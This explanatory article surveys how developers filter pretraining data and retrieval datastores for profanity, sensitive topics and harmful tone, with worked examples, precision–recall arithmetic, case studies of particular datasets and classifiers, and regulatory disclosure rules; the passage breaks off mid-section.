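# Filtering Training Data and Retrieval Datastores for Profanity, Sensitive Topics and Harmful Tone

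## What is being filtered, and at which points can a filter act?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, most of it from the web, which includes pornography, threats, racial abuse and instructions for making weapons. Developers therefore remove some text before a model learns from it. Many deployed models also look up documents in a second collection before they answer, and the people who run them can filter that collection too. In both cases, filtering means running a program over the text and discarding whatever fails its test.

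A filter may target swear words, whole subjects such as suicide or explosives, or a hurtful tone. A text with one of these features often lacks the others.

### One page, two routes

On a public forum for student nurses, someone who has just passed an exam might start a thread asking how to talk to a patient who may be suicidal. Others reply with congratulations, advice and some abuse, and the page grows to about 600 words.

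One route takes the thread into pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns language and facts. The text usually comes from a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of pages saved by a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps in unusual detail. A team at the Allen Institute for AI built this family of open models, starting from 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed spam and adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses, then dropped pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion. Two classifiers (programs that assign a text a label or a score) then marked every page, one with a topic from a list of 24 that includes "Adult Content" and "Politics",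 the other with a quality score. The team used these marks to decide how much of each kind to include. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those crawled.

The nurses' thread would probably get past the blocklist, which checks web addresses and not the text itself. Much of what this pipeline removed was cut for being junk or duplicated, not for being offensive, so a developer who wants to remove abuse has to add a filter for it.

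If the thread passes the filters, the training software feeds it to the model in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each error in predicting the next token slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model has no copy of the thread on file, only the thread's small effect on those numbers, mixed with the effects of the rest of the training data.

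Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less text to shape how the model behaves. This text might be examples of good answers, or pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. A reply from the nurses' forum could also appear here as an example to imitate. Developers can filter this data too.

The other route involves no training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The documents come from a datastore, an indexed collection that the operator prepares in advance. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built one from 639 million documents, including Common Crawl pages and posts from the forums Reddit and Stack Exchange, all of which developers also use for pretraining. They split the documents into 1.9 billion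 passages of 256 words, called chunks, which are the units that a datastore indexes and returns. The nurses' thread would be split into three chunks.

A small model, the encoder, turns each chunk into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It converts each question the same way. The system then scores chunk *i* as *q* · *p<sub>i</sub>*, multiplying the question's list *q* and the chunk's list *p<sub>i</sub>* entry by entry and adding the results. Comparing a question exactly with 1.9 billion chunks would take too much memory and time, so Lyu and colleagues use a rough search to find candidates and rank only those exactly. The system puts the best three or ten chunks before the question in the model's input. If a user asks how to raise the subject of suicide with a patient, a piece of the nurses' thread may reach the model within a second,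 and the answer may quote it, including the abuse.

Splitting a document into chunks separates text from its context. A chunk that starts halfway through a discussion lacks the question that prompted it. *ConTra* (2026) treats this as a fundamental problem of retrieval, because each chunk has to be searchable on its own, yet the system needs the surrounding document to rank it correctly. A filter that works on chunks has the same problem. If a student quotes an insult to report it to the moderators, and the split falls between the quotation and the complaint, the filter receives the insult without the complaint.

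### Undoing a decision

The main difference between training data and a datastore is how easily text can be removed later. An operator who finds an abusive reply in a datastore can delete the entry, and the system can then no longer retrieve it. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed a system to allow this kind of removal. They trained a model only on text with few or no legal restrictions and kept riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a datastore from which authors could withdraw their work at any time. They write that removing such text from a model after training is infeasible.

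The sure way to remove a page's influence from a model is to retrain it without that page. Adding text that a filter removed by mistake also requires more training. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their moderately sized research model took about 56 days, including 47 days of pretraining, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. *Position* (2026) acknowledges that retraining the largest models after a deletion is often prohibitively expensive, and that the developer may no longer have the original pipeline or adequate records of the data.

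Building a datastore takes much less computation than pretraining on the same text. Indexing runs the text once through a small encoder, while pretraining runs it through a much larger model and then makes a backward pass to update that model's weights. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, most of them from web crawls.

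Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without fully retraining it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes full retraining as the trivial solution that almost nobody can afford, but the cheaper methods are approximate and hard to check. A model may appear to have forgotten something while traces persist in its parameters, and according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), carefully constructed prompts can bring those traces out. *Position* therefore argues that a model should not count as having unlearned some content merely because it no longer reveals it.

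Because both routes can start from the same crawl, the nurses' thread may be in both the datastore and the pretraining data. Deleting the chunk from the datastore stops the system from retrieving and quoting the page, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned from the page in training.

Filters can also act at later points. *Purifying AI*, an IBM guide by Jonker and Gomstyn, describes a detector for hate speech, abuse and profanity. It can clean pretraining data, supply a reward for inoffensive answers while developers adjust a model's behaviour, or check a deployed model's answers and replace the bad ones with a notice. A classifier that checks prompts or answers while a system is in use is called a guardrail model. It doesn't change the underlying model or the datastore.

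### Words, topics and tone

Here are four posts from the imaginary thread. The last contains a slur against people with intellectual disabilities, partly masked.

| Post | Profanity | Sensitive topic | Harmful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You fucking did it, congratulations!" | yes | no | no |
| "Ask the patient directly whether he has thought about suicide, and whether he has a plan." | no | yes | no |
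| "How lovely that people like you can study nursing now. Do ask if the long words are a problem." | no | no | yes |
| "Nobody wants you on a ward, you r-tard." | yes | no | yes |

Profanity consists of swear words, obscenities and slurs, whatever the speaker intends. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) separates ordinary swear words from slurs that refer to an identity, and notes that people can use both without hatred, to show emotion or to signal that they belong to a group.

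A sensitive topic is a subject that some developer or law treats with special care, regardless of how people discuss it. Grammarly's *Detecting Delicate Text* uses "delicate" for writing on emotional or potentially triggering subjects, and stresses that it need not be toxic. Writing on a single topic can vary widely. For suicide, *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) distinguishes posts that encourage it, which are illegal in some countries, from posts that support people at risk, with a grey area between them where the effect depends on the wording and the reader. *Towards Safer Pretraining* makes a similar distinction for whole web pages, sorting them by intent into "topical" and "toxic".

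Harmful tone is a manner of address, such as contempt, threat or condescension, that can hurt people even when the text contains no banned word or topic. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French, has one category for microaggressions, which are apparently neutral statements that subtly convey condescension, and another for hateful proposals in a polite or benevolent form. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that hate speech can also work through stereotypes and sarcasm, without slurs.

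A list of swear words applied to all four posts catches the slur, but it also deletes the congratulations and misses the condescension. Adding "suicide" to the list deletes the clinical advice as well. A topic classifier set to find suicide flags only the advice, which is probably the most useful of the four posts. A tone filter should remove the two hostile posts and keep the other two, but to do that it has to account for who is speaking to whom, and in what spirit.

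Existing classifiers often rely on individual words. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, by the makers of the open Detoxify classifiers, reports that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7 percent toxic, but 0.05 percent without "stupid." The documentation for one of these models, *unbiased toxic roberta*, warns that the model is likely to label swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

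Such a score is usually called "toxicity", a term that blurs the distinctions in the table. The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that is due to close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service also returns separate scores for profanity, insult, threat and identity attack, but that research relying on it tends to keep only the overall score. The service also scores each short text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) use "toxic" to mean only that a document triggered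 the classifier, whether or not a human reader would consider it toxic.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a text. Longpre and colleagues report that Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

A false positive is an acceptable text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Google's online machine learning course uses these counts to define the standard measures of precision and recall. For a harmful-text filter, precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.

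Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter flags 150 posts, 80 of them harmful. Its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Its precision is 80 out of 150, or about 53 percent, so nearly half of the posts it deletes are harmless. Raising the threshold might cut the flagged posts to 60, with 54 of them harmful. Precision then rises to 90 percent, while recall falls to 54 percent. Adjusting the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other.

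Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when harmful text is rare. The filter with 150 flags is 99.1 percent accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. Wrongly removing acceptable text is called over-removal, and even a low rate of it adds up in a large dataset. The filter with 150 flags wrongly flags 70 of the 9,900 acceptable posts, about 0.7 percent. With the same error rate and the same share of harmful text, it would delete about 68 million acceptable pages from the 9.7 billion web documents that Ettinger and colleagues had after removing duplicates.

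These calculations assume that someone has settled which posts are harmful, but people disagree about that, especially when judging tone. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of work on toxicity among software engineers, notes that a broad definition risks flagging harmless language, while a narrow one may miss implicit hostility. Its example is a programmer who calls a technical chore a "pain in the ass". Whether flagging that remark is a false positive depends on the guidelines.

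### What the filters are for

Developers filter data with two aims. One is to reduce slurs and contempt in a model's output. Jonker and Gomstyn warn that a model trained on hateful text could produce harmful output. The other aim is to limit the information a model learns, since instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous whatever their tone. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

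Filters for profanity and tone mostly serve the first aim and topic filters the second, but the division is not exact. A developer who removed every page about suicide to keep a model from encouraging it would also remove advice on how to ask a patient about it. A model used to moderate a forum needs to recognise abuse that it should never produce.

The aim of a filter also affects where its threshold should be set. If one surviving document could supply a missing step in making a weapon, a developer may favour recall and accept losing many harmless chemistry pages. A few missed posts matter less when the target is rude language, so there is a stronger case for precision. The aims are harder to separate in a datastore, because a retrieved chunk gives the model both a fact and a way of phrasing it.

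## Which categories of content do developers and regulators screen out?

Child sexual abuse material is the only category that nobody argues for keeping. Every other category, from swear words to political speech, includes some useful text, and developers differ in how much they delete and how much they tell the public about it.

### Child sexual abuse material

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 entries that probably pointed to child sexual abuse material. He relied largely on hash matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares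 it with those of known abuse images, so that nobody has to look at the pictures.

LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. That is about one link in 2.5 million, so the loss of training data was negligible. The cleaning did not change models already trained on the original dataset, and Thiel urged distributors to withdraw those based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

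Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so developers can't argue, as they can for hate speech, that a model must be trained on examples to recognise them. Written guidance that helps teachers spot grooming, however, shares much of its vocabulary with abusive text, and a filter that deleted both would remove protective information.

### Pages about a harm and pages that promote it

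The same problem comes up in most other categories, because much of what people write about a harmful subject is meant to inform or protect. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by a Microsoft team, therefore labels pages by how they treat a harm as well as by subject. Its five classes of harm are hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Within each class, a page is Safe if it is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or helps people do it. IBM's introduction to ethical hacking is Topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic. A page on how to vomit quickly and quietly is also Toxic, under self-inflicted harm. The student nurse's advice to ask a patient about suicide would be Topical.

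To build a test set, the team drew a million random pages from Common Crawl and used a deliberately broad prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. Two specialists then labelled 491 pages chosen to cover every class. Their agreement was fairly high, at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team wrote a second, more careful prompt and tested it against these labels. It found Toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API. It did worse on hate and violence, with a recall of 0.61, which the team attributes to pages that report a hateful incident without endorsing it.

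The team then ran this prompt on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are widely used datasets that other developers made by cleaning Common Crawl. The table gives the percentage of pages that were Toxic, then the percentage that were Topical. A page can fall into more than one class.

| Class of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
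| Ideological harm | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Any class | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

Sexual content accounts for more than half of the Toxic pages in Common Crawl. C4, whose makers deleted pages containing words from a list of obscenities, has less than a quarter as much sexual content. The word list had no visible effect on hate, which is slightly more common in C4 than in the raw crawl. The comparison is imperfect because quality filters also removed many shopping pages, which raised the share of everything that remained.

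A developer who deleted every page about the five harms from C4 would lose about three Topical pages for each Toxic page removed. For hate and violence alone, the developer would lose about nine.

All these shares are estimates from an error-prone prompt, and those for the rarest classes are the least certain. The team measured the prompt's precision on a small set in which harmful pages were common. On the open web, where perhaps one page in 500 promotes hate or violence, false alarms could make up much of what the prompt flags.

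Running a large model over trillions of words is expensive, so the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate the prompt's results. It has 149 million parameters, reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and rates the page separately for each class of harm. The team trained it on 253,000 pages labelled using the prompt. They measure its accuracy with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low. HarmFormer's F1 for Toxic pages is 0.85 overall, 0.91 for sexual content, 0.88 for self-inflicted harm and 0.76 for illegal activities, but only 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence. For hate and violence, it misses 56 percent of the Toxic pages, and 41 percent of the pages it flags are not Toxic.

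The labels in this test came from the prompt, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.73 and a precision of 0.64 on a separate set of 1,680 sentences that OpenAI published for testing moderation tools. Perspective API's F1 on the same sentences was 0.66, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Developers could probably use HarmFormer to remove pornography, but if they used it to filter hate, it would miss more than half of the hateful content and delete a good deal of news reporting.

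The team also took 10,376 passages from the labelled pages and gave the opening of each to six models that had only been pretrained, to see how they would continue it. The output was Toxic for 76 percent of Toxic openings and 12 percent of Safe or Topical ones. The team didn't train a model on data filtered by HarmFormer, so the work doesn't show whether filtering would lower these rates.

### Sexual content, profanity and hate

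Developers are more open about removing pornography than about removing any other legal content. Ettinger and colleagues blocked adult sites by web address. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering "not safe for work" material out of the whole corpus, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Pornography is plentiful, and few companies want a general assistant to write it. The argument for keeping some sexual content is that it includes pages about sexual health, consent and relationships. In FineWeb, these Topical pages outnumber the Toxic ones.

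Filters often target swear words and sexual vocabulary as signs of other content, usually pornography or abuse, but these words are an unreliable sign of either. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for the training data of a Swiss language model and looked up terms from a dictionary of insults and slurs. The top results for "Halt die Fresse", a coarse German way of saying "shut up", included a parody encyclopedia, a collection of jokes and sayings, some spam and a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase. A search engine ranks pages that repeat a phrase above pages that use it once, so these results aren't a fair sample of German swearing.

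For hate and harassment, developers tend to use classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes a filter that covers nine languages. The developers trained a classifier for each language on examples of abuse and of bias concerning race, gender, religion and disability. They then removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language. Removing a fixed share is simple, but the share doesn't depend on how much abuse the data contains. If 1 percent of a language's documents are hateful, at least four fifths of the documents removed in that language are not hateful.

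It is unclear how much hate speech there is to remove. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite an earlier study of Common Crawl that found sexually explicit material on about 2 percent of pages and hate speech on 2 to 6 percent. The Microsoft team's figure for sexual content is nearly the same, but its figure for hate and violence is at least ten times lower. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. The earlier researchers relied on keywords, according to *Towards Safer Pretraining*, while the Microsoft team used a prompt to classify each whole page by its purpose. A news report that quotes a slur may therefore count as hate under the first method and as Topical under the second. Such reports, along with history and writing that argues against hatred, are the main reason not to remove everything that contains hateful language.

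### Violence, self-harm and dangerous knowledge

Removing all violent content is harder to justify, since it includes war reporting and much historical writing. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions filtering pornographic and violent content, as well as material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse, "on a case-by-case basis". The card doesn't define "violent".

Developers rarely mention self-harm by name when they describe their pretraining data. Filtering out pages that encourage it risks also removing advice like that in the nurses' thread and writing by people in distress. In the Microsoft data, extreme dieting and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) together make up 91 percent of the Toxic pages on self-inflicted harm. Some of these pages may be by people describing their own distress, so even a careful scheme may not separate such writing from pages that encourage self-harm.

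Filters applied at different stages can treat the same text about drugs differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four pretraining filters with guardrail models. Annotators marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse, including an advertisement for cannabis gummies. The pretraining filters let this advertisement through, but two guardrail models labeled it unsafe and a third labeled it controversial. A model trained on such text may repeat brand names and sales phrases when someone asks about drugs. The audit also includes a case where removal would be a mistake, a sentence of practical medical information that one annotator wanted to keep because people with the condition would otherwise lose it.

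Chen and colleagues built a weapons filter, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one for text related to biological threats. One objection to both filters is that doctors and vaccine researchers need much of the same biological information.

### Personal data

Filters for personal data look for details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses because a model may memorise them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which researchers recovered such details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by querying it.

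Developers usually alter pages that contain personal information instead of deleting them. The Apertus team anonymised personal information in its pretraining data, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes scrubbing sensitive identifying details from all pretraining data. Anthropic has also tried to address the problem after pretraining. It wrote in a 2024 privacy document that it trains its Claude models not to repeat personal data that the training text happened to contain, even if a user asks.

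Masking also has a drawback, though a smaller one. A crisis line's phone number looks much like a private one, so a program that masks every phone number in the nurses' thread would hide both. Names are even harder to mask well, because a model needs the names of politicians and authors to answer ordinary questions.

### Political speech and the law

China has the most specific rules on what training data may contain, and they cover political speech. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. It directs developers to assess each source before and after collecting data from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal or unhealthy" information. The phrase refers to an existing list of 20 kinds of online content. Most developers also screen out some of these,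 such as obscenity. Others are political, such as content that endangers national unity or incites people to subvert state power. The list also includes vulgar content, so crude language can count towards the 5 percent.

The threshold applies to a whole source, not to single pages, so a forum where 6 percent of the posts break the rules is excluded entirely. If a source passes, the developer must still filter it with keywords, classifiers and human checks. In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly sampled items from the finished training data, at least 96 percent must be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025. Such standards are formally voluntary, but the authorities have used these requirements when deciding whether to register a public AI service.

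Outside China, filters are more likely to remove political text under headings such as misinformation or extremism. The Microsoft scheme has a class for such text called ideological harm, and its example of a Toxic page is a Reddit thread whose title is a question, containing an expletive, about why conservatives are the way they are. More people would call that rude than would call it indoctrination. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, one annotator objected to removing a different sentence because of the "loss of some political points of view". The audit argues that a model can't represent a viewpoint that was missing from its training data.

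False claims are similarly hard to filter, because people have to repeat a claim to refute it. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched an English dataset for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages arguing that they do and a parenting site explaining that the measles vaccine does not. A filter that looked only for the claim would remove both kinds of page.

The European Union takes a different approach from China's, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content under Article 53 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which includes details about the removal of illegal content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market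 then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The Commission will not audit the training content itself, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

Because this part of the template covers illegal content, a provider can complete it without mentioning profanity, contempt or lawful political speech. The public therefore depends on what developers choose to reveal about most categories in this field.

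### What developers disclose

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on English-language models, most of them found through six public leaderboards. It groups the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight strategies.

Some developers select text for its quality and exclude harmful text only as a side effect. The developers of BERT, an early Google model, used authoritative sources: Wikipedia and a collection of books. Others collected pages from popular links, such as those in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Others, including the developers of GPT-3, used a quality classifier to discard pages that were too different from chosen reference texts.

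Developers remove content directly with toxicity classifiers, rules such as word lists, and blocklists of web addresses. The remaining strategies are human involvement and what the survey calls a safety policy. As an example of human involvement, volunteers at community events chose which websites to crawl for the BLOOM model. Under a safety policy, the developer states that it applied its own rules but gives little detail. The survey puts Google's Gemini in this group, along with Meta's Llama 3, whose developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

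Stranisci and Hardmeier list no filtering strategy for ten models, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They report that developers of the first models ignored the problem of harmful content, a later group published their filters and data, and most developers now release neither. As an example of vague wording, they quote Google's report on its Gemma models, which mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for harmful or low-quality content. Because the sample follows the leaderboards, part of the decline in disclosure may come from companies that guard their methods replacing researchers who publish them as the builders of leading models.

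Documents from 2026 largely support the survey's findings. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but names no category of content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names only one category, personal information. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, gives slightly more detail. It lists keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers as measures that "may" help to exclude illegal material, but doesn't give a threshold or the amount of text removed.

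Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* refers only to "safety filtering" in general, whereas the later card for Gemini 3 Pro names pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google writes that its process "may" involve filtering these three kinds of content, so a reader can't tell whether it did so for a particular model.

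The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the EU summaries. By early December 2026 it had found 80 and judged that another 46 models lacked one, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. For transparency, it gives OpenAI's and Google's summaries a C+ and most of Anthropic's a C, while Apertus gets an A and a summary from the French company Pleias an A+. The grades cover the whole summary, including data sources and copyright, so they are only a rough guide to openness about filtering. The lab addresses filtering more directly in an August post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which criticises phrases like "may use" because they leave people unsure whether a company took any action. The post also points out that xAI's summary for Grok mentions no measures to remove child sexual abuse material, the one category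 in which removal is uncontroversial.

Developers who release a model's parameters have a particular reason to filter the training data. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a guardrail model, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. Altemir Marinas and colleagues therefore call analysis of the training data the primary defence for open models.

The table below shows how developers usually treat each category in pretraining data. Companies that run a datastore add categories of their own, such as salary records.

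| Category | Usual treatment | What a blanket filter would also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Removal, with hash matching for images | Nothing worth keeping among images; protective guidance among texts |
| Pornography | Removal by web address or classifier | Sexual health and consent education |
| Profanity and sexual vocabulary | Word lists in some datasets, no stated policy in many | Jokes, quotations and friendly swearing |
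| Hate and harassment | Toxicity classifiers, with a threshold or a fixed share to cut | History, news reports and arguments against hatred |
| Violence | Occasional filtering, seldom with a definition | War reporting and history |
| Self-harm | Seldom a separate category in developers' documents | Clinical advice and accounts of distress |
| Weapons knowledge | Removal in some experiments, mainly for biological and chemical threats | Medicine, biology and chemistry |
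| Personal data | Masking or reduction, while the rest of the page stays | Crisis lines and other public contact details |
| Political speech | Removal in China under national standards; elsewhere mostly under headings such as misinformation | Minority opinions and the refutation of false claims |

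## How does a filter decide what to remove?

A filter computes a number for a piece of text, such as a count of words on a blocklist or a probability of abuse, and removes the text if the number passes a threshold. Methods differ in what information goes into that number and in how much computing they need. A web crawl contains billions of pages, so even a test that takes a tenth of a second per page would be very slow to run on all of it.

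### Word lists

The simplest filter checks each word of a page against a list. The C4 dataset, built from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive, excludes every page that contained even one entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

The list comes from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company that used it to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its search box. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledges that the answer is subjective. An overcautious entry removes only one suggestion from a search box, but in C4 it removes every page that uses the word.

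Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist. Their version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while the standard one has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the surviving ones about 430.

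A filter that removes any page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long pages, because each extra word is another chance of a match. If listed words turn up at random, on average once in every 10,000 words whatever the page's length, a 500-word page has about a 5 percent chance of containing one and a 5,000-word page has about a 39 percent chance.

Filters for later datasets often count matches instead of removing a document at the first one. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists a flagged-word ratio among the filters for ROOTS, the training data of the BLOOM model. The ratio divides the number of matches by the document's length, so a novel with a few obscenities can stay in the dataset. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a filter for IBM's programming models that counts the listed words in each code file, including its comments. The developers set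 the cut-off after studying the distribution of the counts and reading some of the files.

Neither method distinguishes between a word's senses, so a list containing "cock" matches a page about poultry. A list also misses a swear word with a digit in place of a letter, unless someone has added that spelling.

### Web addresses

A filter that checks only a page's address needs no text, so developers can run it before the slower step of extracting the page's text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe such a filter in detail. They used it for all their adult-content filtering because word lists tend to delete medical and legal pages, and classifiers tend to delete writing from minorities.

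Penedo and colleagues' filter has two parts. The first is a list of 4.6 million banned domains taken from UT1, a regularly updated list originally meant for university networks. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used UT1 earlier, and notes that schools use it to control internet access and that people and robots both add to it. About 99 percent of the entries Penedo and colleagues took are adult sites and only 390 are in the category for hate and racism, so the list mainly filters out pornography.

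The second part scores the words in the address itself, using lists of different severity:

- A term from the strictest list bans the page wherever it occurs, even inside a longer word or broken up by punctuation.
- A term such as "porn" bans the page only if it stands as a whole word.
- Milder terms such as "sex" or "webcam" ban the page only if at least two of them occur.

The rules keep short, ambiguous strings off the strictest list because they can appear inside harmless words, as "ass" does in "massachusetts". The two-match rule protects medical and legal pages that have only one suspicious word in the address.

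Penedo and colleagues tried the domain list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. They then checked by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for much of what the list removed. These domains included blogging platforms and popular-culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and a single entry in an address filter can remove all of a domain's pages.

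The same feature makes address lists a poor fit for forums, where one domain hosts both the nurses' thread and whatever else people post. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Dolma*, a three-trillion-token dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, by blocking individual forums on Reddit. They excluded 26,123 that were banned or marked as unsuitable for work, including any where more than 10 percent of posts carried that mark.

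Some developers block a whole site based on the words on its pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking a host when more than 0.5% of its pages contained prohibited expressions. The developers preferred recall to precision, so they acknowledge that their blocklist includes many harmless sites.

### Linear classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples which words matter and how much. Soldaini and colleagues trained theirs with fastText, an open-source library designed for speed. It stores a list of numbers for each word, averages these lists over a sentence to get *x*, and computes a score

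*s* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *x* + *b*)</sup>)

where *w* and *b* are weights that training has adjusted. The sum *w* · *x* + *b* is large when the sentence contains many words that were common in the abusive examples, and the outer formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike a word list, the method can offset one suspicious word against several innocent ones. But averaging discards word order, so "the nurse insulted the patient" and "the patient insulted the nurse" get the same score. FastText can also count short sequences of words, which recovers a little of the order.

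Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages labeled by human raters. They split web pages into sentences and deleted each sentence that scored above a threshold. A classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions may be less reliable on other text it has to score, such as a novel or a clinical leaflet.

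The team tested two thresholds. At 0.4, the filters removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text, and at 0.0004, between 29.1 and 34.9 percent. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the lower threshold removed even sentences that the filters rated only slightly suspect. The team chose 0.4 to keep enough text for its target of two to three trillion tokens. Its filters for quality, harmful content and duplicates mostly removed different text, so the total removed was close to the sum of what each filter removed.

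Simple filters need little computing time, even on very large datasets. Soldaini and colleagues reproduced C4's rules in their own software, which took 122 processor-hours to process each terabyte. They estimate that one large rented machine could process all 200 terabytes of their raw data in five days.

### Transformer classifiers

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represent each word in relation to the words around it. A classifier built this way can therefore respond to phrasing. Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, describe the IBM detector that Jonker and Gomstyn's guide introduced. They started from BERT, a small open language model, and trained it further on sentences with a label for hateful, abusive or profane content. They illustrate it with four versions of a sentence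 about "those people", which differ only in the description:

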